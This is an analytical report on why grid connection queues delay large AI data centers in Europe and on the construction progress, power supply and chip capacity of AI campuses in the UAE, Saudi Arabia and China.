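Many of these figures are upper limits or promised dates, and they cover sites of 20 or 50 MW as well as gigawatt projects. No European data center draws a gigawatt yet, so nobody has measured how long it takes to connect one of that size. A site beside a strong 400 kV substation may take less than ten years to connect, and one that needs a new line through a populated area may take more than six.

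### Why the queues grew

Until recently, most European grid operators handled connection requests in the order they arrived. Under this rule, a developer with no customer, permit or money can block capacity that a finished building next door could use.

Britain's connection queue is the best-documented case. Ofgem's *Curate* (2026), a consultation on reforming the queue, reports that contracted demand grew from 41 GW in November 2024 to 125 GW in June 2025. About 73 GW of that was for data centers, in 315 projects. Forty of these projects were for 500 MW or more each and total 31 GW, more than two-thirds of Britain's peak demand. Only about 2 GW of data centers have a connection so far, according to *Britain's data centre boom is a queue* (Anthony, GridteamAI, 2026).

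Ofgem attributes the growth to land prices. A field becomes far more valuable once it has planning permission and a grid connection, and joining the queue costs little. A developer can therefore apply for ten sites, sell one to a technology company and still make a profit. When many developers do this, connections become scarcer and every place in the queue gains value, which attracts more applications. Owners of other projects have also switched to data centers. Between May 2024 and August 2025, they converted at least 9 GW of planned batteries in the British transmission queue to planned data centers.

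It is hard to tell how much of the queue is speculative. Building all 73 GW would cost about £693 billion by Ofgem's estimate, or 23% of Britain's yearly economic output. But the National Energy System Operator (NESO), which runs the queue, found 71 data centers with financing and a final investment decision, according to a survey cited in Greenberg Traurig's *The New Race for Power*. Those would use about 20 GW, so removing every speculative project would still leave demand equal to 44% of the national peak.

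Speculative projects also delay construction. RTE (2025), the French transmission operator, warns that uncertainty about which industrial projects are real can hold up investment in the grid. At first the grid is short of capacity only on paper, but if the operator waits for proof that projects are real before it builds, the grid becomes physically short of capacity.

### Reforms in 2025 and 2026

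In April 2026, Germany replaced its first-come, first-served rule for grid connections with a ranking by readiness. Projects now compete in rounds, and those with secured land, good prospects of getting permits and solid finances get priority. In the first round, 54 of 346 projects won offers, for 23 of the 156 GW requested, according to Clean Energy Wire's *Germany's grid operators grant 23 GW in new connections* (2026). Data centers got 5.6 GW and batteries 12.4 GW. The grid operators' announcement, *54 neue Netzanschlüsse im ersten Reifegradverfahren der Übertragungsnetzbetreiber vergeben* (2026), lists 12 data centers among the winners, so they average about 470 MW each.

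The economy ministry also plans a law to secure grid access for data centers and industry, which batteries have crowded out (Clean Energy Wire, 2026, *Germany to secure transmission grid connections for data centres and industry*). But ranking applicants better cannot create capacity, and Hamburg gave out no new capacity in its first allocation round in 2026 (Jendrischik, 2026, *Hamburg stoppt neue Großanschlüsse ans Stromnetz*).

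Britain is considering a much larger deposit. Ofgem proposes that developers of data centers above 40 MW guarantee between £237,500 and £712,500 per megawatt, which they would get back when they start taking power. For a 1.3 GW site this comes to between £309 million and £926 million, at least a hundred times the German deposit. Developers would also have to show at set dates that they had a customer, had ordered electrical equipment and could pay for the project. A company building for its own use would meet the customer requirement easily, while a land speculator would find it much harder.

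The British government also wants to move strategically important projects ahead of others, as it explains in *Accelerating electricity network connections for strategic demand*. A builder with government backing could connect years sooner if the grid near its site has spare capacity.

France has concentrated on preparing sites in advance. *La Commission de régulation de l’énergie approuve la procédure de raccordement* (2025), from the French energy regulator CRE, announced a fast track for very large users connecting to the 400 kV grid. It applies to suitable sites already identified by the authorities, so some of the study is done before a customer applies. CRE has also approved shared works at Fos-Lavéra, an industrial area near Marseille, ahead of customers' requests. For other projects, the grid operator RTE plans to switch to a "first ready, first served" rule in early 2027, according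 to AtmoGreen Studio's *Raccordement au réseau*. More than 200 industrial projects, totaling 33 GW, are waiting to connect.

There is little evidence that these policies have brought power to a large data center sooner. BloombergNEF's *Powering the Data Center Boom* (2026) reviewed policies in 17 markets and found most of them too new to judge. The clearest result was in Ohio, where a power company's financial requirements cut the queue from more than 30 GW of requests to 13 GW. The winning applicants in Germany received their offers only this month.

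In an earlier reform, Britain's NESO cut its main connection queue from more than 700 GW to 283 GW over the past year. But *Grid queue cut to 283 gigawatts, dates slip* (Anthony, GridteamAI, 2026) reports that 210 of the 340 projects with protected dates still face a change of date or connection point. A shorter queue should eventually help, because engineers will have fewer doubtful projects to study, but the remaining projects still need many of the same lines and transformers.

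### Where the state plans the grid and the power stations

In China, the central government approves major lines and power plants, and state-owned companies build them. In 2022 the government named eight regions as national computing hubs, several of them in the north and west, where power is plentiful. Planners can therefore choose a site, a line and a power source together instead of waiting for a developer to apply.

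China built the Hami–Chongqing line, which is about 2,300 km long and has a capacity of 8 GW, in 22 months. Construction began in August 2023, and the line started operating in June 2025. The 22 months exclude planning, so they aren't directly comparable with the IEA's 5 to 15 years, but even with another two years for planning, the project would have taken less than four years. Germany's SuedLink, a 4 GW line about 700 km long, was originally due in 2022, and its operators have since moved the date to the end of 2028.

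The Gulf's advantage comes mostly from power stations that governments ordered years ago. Construction of the UAE's 5.6 GW Barakah nuclear plant started in 2012. Its first reactor connected to the grid in August 2020, and its fourth entered commercial operation in September 2024. The plant now supplies about a quarter of the country's electricity, which frees gas plants for other uses. A government that controls both the grid and the generators can direct that spare capacity to a data center without making the data center compete in a queue.

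Neither example is a data center connection, and there is not yet evidence from any Chinese or Gulf cluster of how quickly it can draw a gigawatt from the grid. State direction also has limits. The UAE's 5 GW campus would use nearly as much power as Barakah produces, and if the government needed more gas plants, it would have to wait for turbines like other buyers.

### Ways around the queue

#### Closed power stations and factories

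A closed power station leaves behind a substation and high-voltage lines, which can often bring power in as well as take it out. An aluminium smelter can be even better, because its lines already supplied a large, steady load. Lake Mariner, a New York site whose users include G42, is beside a coal plant of about 675 MW that closed in 2020. The site's owner, TeraWulf, began work in 2021, was mining bitcoin by March 2022, and later added AI halls.

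American power projects that started up in 2023 took a median of five years from connection request to operation, according to figures BCG quotes. By that standard, the old connection may have saved about four years, although the first machines used only a small part of its capacity.

EDF, France's state-owned power company, offered developers four of its sites in 2025, with about 2 GW in total, and expected the existing connections to save several years. La Lettre's *EDF prépare ses terrains pour les data centers* (2026) reports that EDF is now setting up a unit to prepare more land, mainly at former thermal power stations. A builder should still ask for a network study before buying such a site, because the region may need the closed station's lines to import electricity, and other customers may already have claimed the capacity. The Rhineland has 15-year waits despite its many coal plants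 and heavy power lines.

#### Supply that the operator may interrupt

Under a non-firm connection, the customer gets power sooner but agrees to use less when the grid is short of capacity. In the earlier example, the two circuits could carry the full 2.5 GW when both were working, so the operator could connect the site without a new line if the site agreed to immediately cut its demand by 0.5 GW whenever a circuit failed. The IEA estimates that such agreements could make room for 750 to 900 GW of the advanced-stage projects now in queues worldwide, most of them renewables and batteries.

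Epoch AI describes arrangements in which a data center cuts its load significantly for 1% to 5% of the time, or roughly 90 to 440 hours a year. The chips in a gigawatt cluster depreciate by an estimated $330 million a month, as calculated earlier, so even stopping the cluster completely for 5% of the time would waste about $17 million a month. Leaving the chips idle until a full connection was ready would waste the whole $330 million each month. A training run can save its progress and resume later, and batteries or backup generators can cover brief reductions in grid power.

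The first Colossus got its 150 MW grid supply on interruptible terms. Nobody has published how long a guaranteed supply would have taken, so the time saved is unknown. According to Slaughter and May's *Grid connection*, the Netherlands now offers three kinds of interruptible rights, and businesses with connections of 60 MW or more must always provide some flexibility.

France may also allow a smaller supply until a site's permanent connection is ready. In March 2026 CRE (2026) supported a draft decree that would let a large site draw up to 240 MW from an existing 400 kV line for three to five years. At a facility-to-IT ratio of 1.3, that would run about 185 MW of IT equipment, or nearly 220,000 H100e at the computing density of Colossus 2. This is about a fifth of a frontier-scale cluster, but it would let the builder start work years earlier.

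#### Starting on on-site generation

At the first Colossus, gas generators let the servers start running as much as nine months before the 150 MW grid supply arrived. The builders of Stargate Abilene also planned to start on gas power, on a larger scale.

The gain could be much larger in Europe. If a grid connection takes seven years and small turbines take 18 to 36 months, on-site generation would bring the start forward by four to five and a half years, less the time needed to install them. Clean Energy Wire reports that some German data center operators are already planning their own gas plants for this reason. Each plant needs a gas pipeline with enough capacity and a permit to run continuously, and either can take years. BloombergNEF warns that plants meant as a stopgap may keep running after the site is connected to the grid, because their owners have already paid for them. In Ireland,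 where new sites need generators or batteries anyway, starting on gas would add less to the cost.

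## Gulf projects: Stargate UAE, Ajman and Saudi Arabia

No Gulf project is close to frontier scale yet, although Gulf governments can give a data center land, money and a grid connection without most of the waits that builders face in Europe. The largest project, Stargate UAE in Abu Dhabi, was due to bring its first 200 MW online by the end of 2026, but nobody had announced an opening by early December. The same developer's smaller data center in Ajman is more than a year late. In Saudi Arabia, work on Humain's largest campus has only recently begun.

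### Stargate UAE

President Trump and the UAE's president, Mohamed bin Zayed, unveiled plans for a 5 GW campus in Abu Dhabi on 15 May 2025. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) says that G42 would lead the project with American partners, starting with a 1 GW data center. Khazna Data Centers, a G42 company, is building that first gigawatt, called Stargate UAE, and OpenAI and Oracle are to operate it, according to Converge Digest.

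| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 15 May 2025 | Public announcement |
| 9 June 2025 | Land clearing begins for two buildings |
| 16 October 2025 | G42 says it has bought all the equipment with long delivery times |
| 16 November 2025 | Both buildings are partly up, with no clear sign of others |
| 5 December 2025 | Mubadala, a state fund that backs G42, promises 200 MW in the third quarter of 2026 |
| 5 June 2026 | First phase now due "before the end of this year" |
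| 5 September 2026 | Khazna expects 200 MW in the fourth quarter |
| 18 November 2026 | Epoch AI lists 0 MW running |

Khaldoon Al Mubarak, who runs Mubadala, gave the third-quarter date. *Stargate UAE's first phase to be completed in third quarter of 2026* (Kamel, 2025) reports that more than 5,000 workers were then on site. TradeArabia's *Largest AI campus outside of US to open in Abu Dhabi* (2026) gave the later date in June. G42 had promised only "2026", so a December opening would meet that target but miss Al Mubarak's by up to three months.

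Nobody has published the number of chips installed. Epoch AI expects the site to have about a sixth of Colossus 2's computing capacity once it reaches 200 MW. G42 has been able to import chips for the site without a US licence since July. Epoch AI's 1 December date for the first 200 MW is a forecast, so a listing that changes to 200 MW after that date would not prove that servers are running.

The period from land clearing to 1 December 2026 is 540 days, or nearly 18 months. Colossus 2 reached a slightly larger capacity in 233 days, but it started with a finished warehouse.

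The lead time for the first 200 MW is longer than 18 months. In October 2025 Khazna's chief executive, Hassan Al Naqbi, praised what the company had achieved "in just 12 months" (The National, *Stargate UAE progress*, 2025). This suggests that work began around October 2024, seven months before the announcement. Counting from then, even an opening in December 2026 would mean a lead time of about 26 months.

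#### The forecast of 1 GW in January 2028

Epoch AI had no evidence of construction beyond the first two buildings, so its forecast for the full gigawatt is based on how long those two should take. In its optimistic case, Khazna starts eight more 100 MW buildings together in December 2025, finishes each in a year and a half, and reaches 1 GW by the third quarter of 2027. Epoch AI thinks Khazna is more likely to stagger the starts over several months, as the builders did at Stargate Abilene. This gives its median estimate of January 2028, with about 2 million H100e at a cost of $37.9 billion.

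Khazna's own target is later. Al Naqbi said in October 2025 that the company aimed to finish within three years, or by October 2028.

The latest image in Epoch AI's listing dates from 16 November 2025. If Khazna did not start the other eight buildings soon after that, it can no longer meet the January 2028 date at the assumed pace. No public evidence shows whether or when it started them.

Even if Stargate UAE is on time, it might not be at the frontier. If the capacity of the largest cluster continued to double every seven months, it would reach about 5.3 million H100e in January 2028, and Stargate UAE would have 38% of that.

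### Ajman and the reasons for its delay

Khazna's data center in Ajman, a small emirate north of Dubai, is the best local evidence of how reliable these dates are. Khazna announced that the site would have 100 MW in 20 halls and be operating by the third quarter of 2025, according to EtihadWE's *Khazna announces the UAE’s first AI-optimised data center* (2024). According to Iqbal's *Construction begins on Khazna data centre in Ajman* (2024), the contractor was Laing O'Rourke, a British construction company, and the cost was about $272 million.

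MEED's *Khazna breaks ground on new UAE data centre projects* (2025) reported that Khazna moved the date to December 2026 in April 2025. The new date covered only an "initial project phase". Jain's *Khazna QAJ1 Ajman Data Center Project*, a profile from a project-tracking firm, puts that phase at 30 MW. Khazna could meet the December date and still have 70 MW to finish.

Company statements about progress also need checking. Khazna said in April 2025 that Ajman's steel structures were complete, but satellite images show that the frame did not near completion until late August. Khazna may have meant that a factory had finished making the steel.

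Khazna has not publicly explained the delay. The war with Iran cannot have caused it, because the company changed the date ten months before the war began. The original date, the third quarter of 2025, was unrealistic because the announcement gave a construction time of 15 months and work had barely begun in mid-October 2024. On that schedule, construction would have ended in January 2026, more than three months late. About 11 months of the delay remain unexplained.

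A change to the cooling system may explain some of the delay. The 2024 announcement mentioned "advanced cooling techniques" without naming liquid cooling, while the April 2025 statement described liquid cooling for AI chips and gave the new date. Liquid cooling needs different pipes, pumps and floor layouts, so adding it after construction had begun would have added months. Khazna announced an industry certification for the facility, including its liquid-cooling design, only in February 2026, according to Business Wire. But the company may have planned liquid cooling from the start without mentioning it.

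Uncertainty about chips is another possible reason. In June 2025, US officials had not yet settled the security conditions for chip exports to the UAE, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *From Oil to AI*. A developer that does not know when its customers will get chips has little reason to pay for 20 finished halls, which would also explain why Khazna split the project into phases.

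Shortages may have contributed too. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) lists specialised equipment and competition for skilled engineers among the causes of delay in Gulf data center projects. DatacenterDynamics reports that another Khazna site, at Mafraq in Abu Dhabi, was delayed by about six months even though it is on government-owned land. This suggests that Ajman's problems were not all local.

| Khazna project | First promised | Latest date | Slip |
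|---|---|---|---|
| Ajman, initial phase | Third quarter of 2025 | December 2026 | About 15 months |
| Mafraq | Mid-2026 | December 2026 | About 6 months |
| Stargate UAE, first 200 MW | Third quarter of 2026 | Fourth quarter of 2026 | Up to 3 months |

More than a quarter of the 110 data center projects due to open worldwide in 2025 were delayed, according to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026). Ajman's delay is long, however, and much of the extra time has gone into fit-out. The roof was well advanced in November 2025, and Epoch AI usually allows 150 days from that stage to running servers, which would have meant April 2026. With a December 2026 opening, this stage would take about 13 months.

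In November 2025, Epoch AI judged the first two Abu Dhabi buildings to be three to six months behind Ajman. If they reached Ajman's stage between February and May 2026, a 150-day fit-out would finish between July and October 2026, and one as slow as Ajman's would finish between March and June 2027. Epoch AI noted that the Abu Dhabi buildings were moving faster, which supports an earlier date, but an opening in the first half of 2027 would not be surprising.

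### Humain's sites in Saudi Arabia

Humain plans to build more than 6 GW of data center capacity in Saudi Arabia and says it is on schedule despite the war, according to a Bloomberg report in Al-Eqtisadiah, *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026). At Epoch AI's estimated cost per gigawatt for Stargate UAE, 6 GW would cost about $227 billion. Humain is trying to raise an initial $2.5 billion from Saudi and foreign investors.

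Humain said in August 2025 that it was building data centers in Riyadh and Dammam, with up to 100 MW each at first, and that they would open in early 2026. It has not published its operating capacity, so outsiders cannot tell how much it runs today or whether those two sites opened on time.

| Project | Size | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Oxagon, on the Red Sea | 1.5 GW planned | Construction of the first 100 MW has begun |
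| Al-Saad, Riyadh | 100 MW, with an option for 200 MW | Humain is seeking a contractor |
| Expansion with Nvidia | Up to 84 MW | First chips planned for the fourth quarter |
| Grid connections | Up to 1 GW | Humain has signed a loan |

In February 2025, the Saudi data center company DataVolt announced a campus in Oxagon, the industrial district of the Neom development zone in north-west Saudi Arabia. It planned to open the first phase in 2028. MEED's *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work* (2026) reported the start of construction on 1 September 2026, about 18 months after the announcement. *Saudi Arabian data center firm races to export compute from NEOM* (Martin, 2026) reports that DataVolt wants to cut development times sharply. If DataVolt finished the first 100 MW in the 15 months that Khazna originally planned for Ajman, the campus would open around December 2027. At Ajman's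 actual pace, it would open in about November 2028.

The Al-Saad project is further behind. Humain was still inviting bids for the $1 billion construction contract in October 2026, according to MEED's *Humain tenders 100MW Riyadh AI data centre* (2026).

The Nvidia expansion would add about 27,000 chips, starting with Blackwell Ultra systems and followed by the newer Vera Rubin in 2027, according to EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026). If all were GB300s, they would provide about 67,500 H100e, or 7% of a frontier-scale cluster. The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) reports that an unnamed American customer will take 50 MW of the 84 MW. Arab News' *Nebius becomes Humain’s first customer for AI giga campus at Neom* (2026) reports that Humain also has an outside customer for its Neom campus, the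 cloud company Nebius. Like G42, Humain may therefore build a large site long before it has a large cluster for its own models.

Most of the region's other projects are still only plans. MEED's *Gulf data centre ambitions face delivery test* (2026) describes the pipeline as "almost entirely at the design stage".

### Land, money, labour and power

Gulf developers build quickly partly because a few people control most of what a project needs. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother, controls G42, which owns most of Khazna. The state owns the main utilities and much of the land. A company with these ties does not have to buy up plots from private owners or outbid speculators for a place in the grid queue.

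Well-funded builders can also order equipment early. G42 had bought all of Stargate UAE's long-lead equipment within about four months of land clearing, though it is unclear from its statement whether this covered the whole gigawatt or only the first 200 MW. In July 2026, Abu Dhabi's MGX raised $49 billion for one of the largest funds ever set up for AI deals.

Foreign workers do almost all construction in the UAE, so a contractor can bring in thousands of people for one site without exhausting the local labour supply. Skilled electrical and cooling engineers are harder to find, and many countries are competing for them. DLA Piper adds that rules requiring companies to hire local people can cause administrative delays in the UAE and Saudi Arabia.

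#### Power supplies

SemiAnalysis says the Abu Dhabi campus will use nuclear, solar and gas power, but there is no public breakdown by source. The first 200 MW should be easy to support because, at the usual 1.3 ratio of facility power to IT power, it needs about 260 MW, or just over 1% of the UAE's current demand.

At 60–80% of a 1.3 GW peak, the full gigawatt of Stargate UAE would use 7 to 9 terawatt-hours (TWh) a year. All the country's data centers used about 3 TWh in 2025, and Wood Mackenzie expects them to use just over 6 TWh in 2030, less than Stargate UAE alone would use at full size, according to figures in Chambers' *Power Generation, Transmission and Distribution 2026* (2026). Wood Mackenzie apparently expects much less of the project to be running by then than Khazna and Epoch AI do. The state electricity buyer, EWEC, may add gas plants, including one at Taweelah, but new large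 turbines would probably arrive after 2030.

Ajman takes most of its power from EtihadWE, the state utility for the northern emirates. In Saudi Arabia, Humain is borrowing to extend the public grid before it has the chips to use the added power. Arab News' *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026) reports two loans to Humain from the National Infrastructure Fund, a state lender. According to Nexithon Technologies' *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026), one provides up to $293 million for chips using about 25 MW, and the other provides up to $373 million for substations and power lines that could serve 1 GW.

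This order makes sense because the grid equipment takes longer to arrive than the chips and costs far less. It also means that a loan for "1 GW" is not evidence of a gigawatt of computing. DataVolt plans to run the Oxagon campus on renewable power.

### The war with Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and Iran responded by firing missiles and drones at Gulf states that host American forces. In March its attacks damaged two Amazon data centers in the UAE and one in Bahrain. Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted in September, according to *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times. In July Iran said it had fired missiles at two Amazon sites in Bahrain, and satellite images showed damage to both.

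Iran has also threatened Stargate UAE directly. In April its armed forces released a video with a map of the supposed site and the caption "Nothing stays hidden from our sight". Two people confirmed to Reuters that the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and has come under attack. There is no public report of damage to Stargate UAE.

Reuters reported on 11 September that the UAE was quietly changing its plans for the 5 GW campus. Four of its six sources expected a network of data centres around the country instead of one 26-square-kilometre campus. Officials were considering air defences, blast-resistant concrete and underground buildings, and might put the most sensitive data inside mountains. The first phase would continue with some added protection, while the rest would go to several locations.

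G42 replied that work was "progressing as planned" and that it continuously reviewed the project's details for security. This is consistent with the Reuters report, since Khazna could finish the first phase on schedule while officials redesign the rest. Reuters could not establish how close the UAE was to a final plan or how the changes would affect costs and dates.

Spreading the UAE's computing capacity across several sites would make it harder to destroy but less useful for one large training run. If the other 4 GW went to eight sites of 500 MW, each would be half the size of Stargate UAE. A job too large for one site would have to run across several, connected by long-distance fibre. Khazna would also need a substation, a high-voltage connection and a cooling plant at every site, and could no longer move its crews from one finished building to the next on the same campus.

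#### Known and possible delay

No company has announced a delay caused by the war. Khazna changed its dates for Ajman and Mafraq in 2025, before the war began. Stargate UAE's delay from the third to the fourth quarter became public three months after the war began, so the war could be the reason. In September Khazna said it had seen no slowdown in customer demand, and Bloomberg's sources said work in Abu Dhabi had continued with protective measures for staff.

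Shipping problems could delay these projects. MEED reported in November that disruption in the Strait of Hormuz had held up pipe deliveries for a large project in Iraq. Ships must also pass through the strait to reach Abu Dhabi's main cargo port. Chips can come by air, but large transformers and chillers may have to land at a port on the UAE's east coast and continue by road. Oxagon is on the Red Sea and can receive ships through the Suez Canal. The Ajman project faces a separate risk because Laing O'Rourke is trying to sell its Middle East business.

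Foreign partners could also hold back. Winston Ma, an investor and professor at New York University, told Bloomberg that without long-term commitments from Western cloud companies, the Gulf's giant projects could become high-tech property without servers. OpenAI has scaled back other foreign Stargate sites, and the first phase of the Abu Dhabi campus is reportedly no longer called Stargate. OpenAI says it is still making good progress there.

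When the site reaches the full gigawatt depends most on when work starts on the remaining eight buildings. In Epoch AI's median forecast, the site reaches 1 GW about 25 months after work starts on the first of them. The table applies that interval to later start dates, then adds eight months for a fit-out as slow as Ajman's.

| Remaining buildings start | 1 GW at Epoch AI's pace | 1 GW with Ajman's fit-out time |
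|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | January 2028 | September 2028 |
| June 2026 | July 2028 | March 2029 |
| December 2026 | January 2029 | September 2029 |
| June 2027 | July 2029 | March 2030 |

Khazna can still meet its October 2028 target at Epoch AI's pace if it started those buildings by September 2026. If it has been waiting for a redesign, the full gigawatt is unlikely before 2029.

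## Chinese projects: Horinger, Zhangbei and newer campuses

No Chinese data center with good public evidence has a tenth of the computing capacity of Colossus 2. The largest that Epoch AI has measured, in the Inner Mongolian city of Ulanqab, has about 123,000 H100e, and Huawei's campus at Horinger, in the same region, has 81,000. Chinese builders have cheap power and plenty of land, but good chips are much harder for them to get. The fastest of them build at about the pace Khazna has managed in Abu Dhabi.

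### Huawei's Horinger campus

After an official ceremony on 8 October 2023, crews began clearing three zones of land at Horinger, near the regional capital, Hohhot. Huawei has built nearly identical three-storey buildings in all three, but those in the North zone have far too few cooling towers for modern AI servers. Epoch AI therefore counts only the West and South zones.

| Date | Building that started | Total IT power (MW) | Total H100e |
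|---|---|---|---|
| 11 June 2025 | 1 | 42 | 19,000 |
| 12 May 2026 | 4 | 87 | 41,000 |
| 18 August 2026 | 5 | 170 | 81,000 |
| December 2026 (forecast) | 2 | 216 | 104,000 |
| February 2028 (forecast) | 6 | 351 | 141,000 |

The first building was running 20 months after land clearing began, and the campus took 34 months to reach 170 MW.

The first three dates come from satellite images that showed a building operating, so the servers may have started weeks earlier. A satellite camera records each colour at a slightly different moment, so a spinning fan leaves coloured traces in the image. On 5 March 2026, Building 4 had its cooling towers, but a crane still stood over it and no water vapour was visible, so the analysts did not count it as operating. By 12 May, its fans were turning and cars were parked out front. For Building 2, the analysts relied on a local government notice of a completion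 filing around 23 September and allowed three more months to install the servers.

The forecast for Building 6 is about 21 months, the average of two precedents. Earlier buildings at Horinger took about two years from the start of the shell to running near full capacity, and a similar building at Huawei's Wuhu campus took an estimated 550 days. In August 2026, Building 6 was the only new building under construction at Horinger, and crews had not started Building 3. According to one unconfirmed report, the site will eventually have 50 buildings.

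Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, infer the type of chips from Huawei's sales, assuming four months between sale and installation. They estimate that about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs are running. The 90% confidence interval for the total is 36,000 to 141,000 H100e. The four AI buildings have enough cooling for 286 MW. Epoch AI reduces this to 216 MW because companies reportedly use only about 76% of the racks in the wider Horinger New Area.

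The H100e figure probably overstates the site's training capacity. Epoch AI rates a 910C at 0.76 of an H100 in 8-bit arithmetic, but Tech Buzz China and Cunningham note that the chip does not natively support the 8-bit floating-point format in which DeepSeek trains its models. Building 6 should get Ascend 950DTs, which do support it. Their peak speed is lower, so the building would add 135 MW but only 37,000 H100e.

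Cottier and Bye calculated in November 2026 that Horinger had 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2. Epoch AI's newer figure for Colossus 2 lowers that share to 5.5%, which means Colossus 2 has about 18 times the capacity of Horinger. It has 7.3 times as much IT power and gets 2.5 times as much computing from each megawatt (7.3 × 2.5 ≈ 18). The main reason for the gap is therefore that Huawei has much less equipment running at Horinger, though weaker chips also contribute.

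### Alibaba's refit at Zhangbei

Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud company, started with existing buildings at Zhangbei, in Hebei province. Epoch AI's *Alibaba Zhangbei* dates the first groundwork to May 2024. Globaïa (2026), which republishes Epoch AI's data, dates the start of new chiller installation to 23 July. By 17 September 2025, three buildings had all their chillers and a large substation had its transmission lines, so Epoch AI counted 85 MW as running.

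Three more buildings brought the site to an estimated 169 MW on 3 January 2026. An image from late December showed snow in the fan openings of some of their chillers. Those chillers were probably off, because the warm air from a running chiller would have melted the snow.

The refitted Zhangbei site provides only about 32,000 H100e. Epoch AI thinks it uses about 213,000 of Nvidia's H20s, which Nvidia slowed down to comply with US export rules, and each is worth 0.15 of an H100. An earlier Epoch AI chart listed the site at about 130,000 H100e, probably because Epoch AI assumed stronger chips. This fourfold difference is a reason to trust the dates and megawatts for Chinese sites more than their computing totals.

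### Newer campuses in Ulanqab

VNET, a Chinese data center operator, began clearing land in Ulanqab on 25 March 2024. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* estimates that the first building started operating on 1 July 2025 with 38 MW, and that three more brought the campus to 221 MW by 1 December. These estimates assume that fit-out took three months after each building was structurally complete, so the evidence is less direct than the fan images from Horinger. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, may own and use the chips, but Epoch AI considers this speculative.

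| Project | Starting point | IT power (MW) | Days from start of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horinger, first building | Empty land | 42 | 612 |
| Zhangbei | Existing buildings | 169 | 612 |
| VNET, first four buildings | Cleared land | 221 | 616 |
| Stargate UAE, forecast | Cleared land | 200 | 540 |
| Colossus 2, first cluster | Existing warehouse | 239 | 233 |

Reusing existing buildings gave Alibaba no visible advantage over VNET, which built more capacity from scratch in almost the same time. The refit needed a new cooling plant, and building its substation may have taken as long as putting up a new building shell would have. But Epoch AI had only two high-resolution images of Zhangbei, so the first 85 MW could have been running well before September 2025.

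VNET's campus did not grow in the first half of 2026. In May, its next building had all its chillers but an unfinished roof. It may start operating by the end of the year. Epoch AI expects nine buildings to provide 700 MW and 388,000 H100 equivalents by late 2027 or early 2028. The early buildings each took about a year from land clearing to operation, but the later ones are on course to take two.

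Envision, a Chinese green-energy company, opened another campus in Ulanqab on 6 August 2026. *Envision, DeepSeek’s Ulanqab pivot taps China’s energy strengths, natl plan* (2026), an article in the state-run newspaper Global Times, gives the campus's planned capacity as 2 GW and reports the company's claim that it can support a million chips. Neither figure shows that chips are already running.

DeepSeek also plans a gigawatt-scale site in the region. It wants at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs there, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026). That is equivalent to about 80,000 H100e and is half of the 950DTs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. DeepSeek intends to use the chips for inference and currently has no plans to train on them. If the chips need as much power as Epoch AI assumes for Horinger's Building 6, even a full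 gigawatt of 950DTs would provide only about 270,000 H100e.

### Z.ai's gigawatt data center

Z.ai, the developer of the GLM models, may already have completed a 1 GW data center that uses only Chinese-made chips. Bloomberg reported the completion on 20 July 2026, citing a person familiar with the matter, and said that Z.ai had switched on part of the site. Tom's Hardware's *Z.ai powers up a 1-gigawatt AI data center* adds that Z.ai has built or operates several clusters of more than 10,000 chips each.

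The gigawatt is the site's design capacity. If its chips deliver as much compute per megawatt as those at Horinger, the full site would provide about 480,000 H100e if the gigawatt refers to IT power, or about 370,000 if it refers to facility power. No public figure is available for the capacity already running.

A single cluster could be much smaller still. One with 10,000 910Cs would provide 7,600 H100e, less than 1% of a frontier-scale cluster, and need about 15 MW. TechNode (2026) mentions the clusters separately from the new site, so some may be elsewhere. Clusters of about 10,000 chips are common in China. In April 2026, for example, Alibaba and China Telecom opened one with 10,000 of Alibaba's own chips in the southern city of Shaoguan, according to Quartz (2026).

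Cottier and Bye searched China's main data center hubs and reviewed several of the largest candidates in depth. They concluded that only VNET's campus and Huawei's at Wuhu were likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. Epoch AI now puts Wuhu lower, at 53,000 H100e. Unless the search missed Z.ai's site, the part of it in operation was probably still small in November. The site's construction start date is not public, so it is not evidence of how quickly a Chinese company can build a gigawatt of capacity.

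### Why the sites grow slowly

A chip shortage may have left Building 4 at Horinger waiting for equipment. The building was structurally complete on 24 February 2025 except for several cooling towers, but the first image of it running came almost 15 months later. Epoch AI usually allows three to five months for this stage. The missing towers could instead have caused the delay, although Huawei had little reason to hurry them if it had no chips to cool.

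Electricity is a less likely cause. Fortune (2026) reports that power costs less in China than in many parts of the United States, and that Chinese investment in generation and transmission makes it easier to add data centers. Builders can also work quickly when they have a reason to. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) gives a pace of 100 MW in 12 months. Huawei says the Wuhan Supercomputing Center, which used Huawei's prefabricated modules, took 172 days.

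Huawei has also sold too few 910C chips to build a frontier-scale site from them alone. By the end of March 2026, it had sold about 907,000, equal to roughly 690,000 H100e. Even if all of them had gone to Horinger, the campus would have less than half the capacity of Colossus 2. Chinese AI companies still want more high-end chips, though Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* describes the shortage as "a managed condition rather than a crisis".

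Horinger's slow growth must be due partly to Huawei's choices about where to send chips and when to build, not just to the chip shortage. The campus has only about 11% of the 910Cs sold, and Huawei could have kept more for itself.

Building in stages is consistent with some of the dates. Huawei cleared all three zones in 2023 but had not started Building 3 almost three years later. VNET built more at once at first, with nine buildings under construction by August 2025, but its western buildings later progressed more slowly than the first ones had. Staging can explain why a campus has few buildings, but not why a nearly complete one stands unused for a year.

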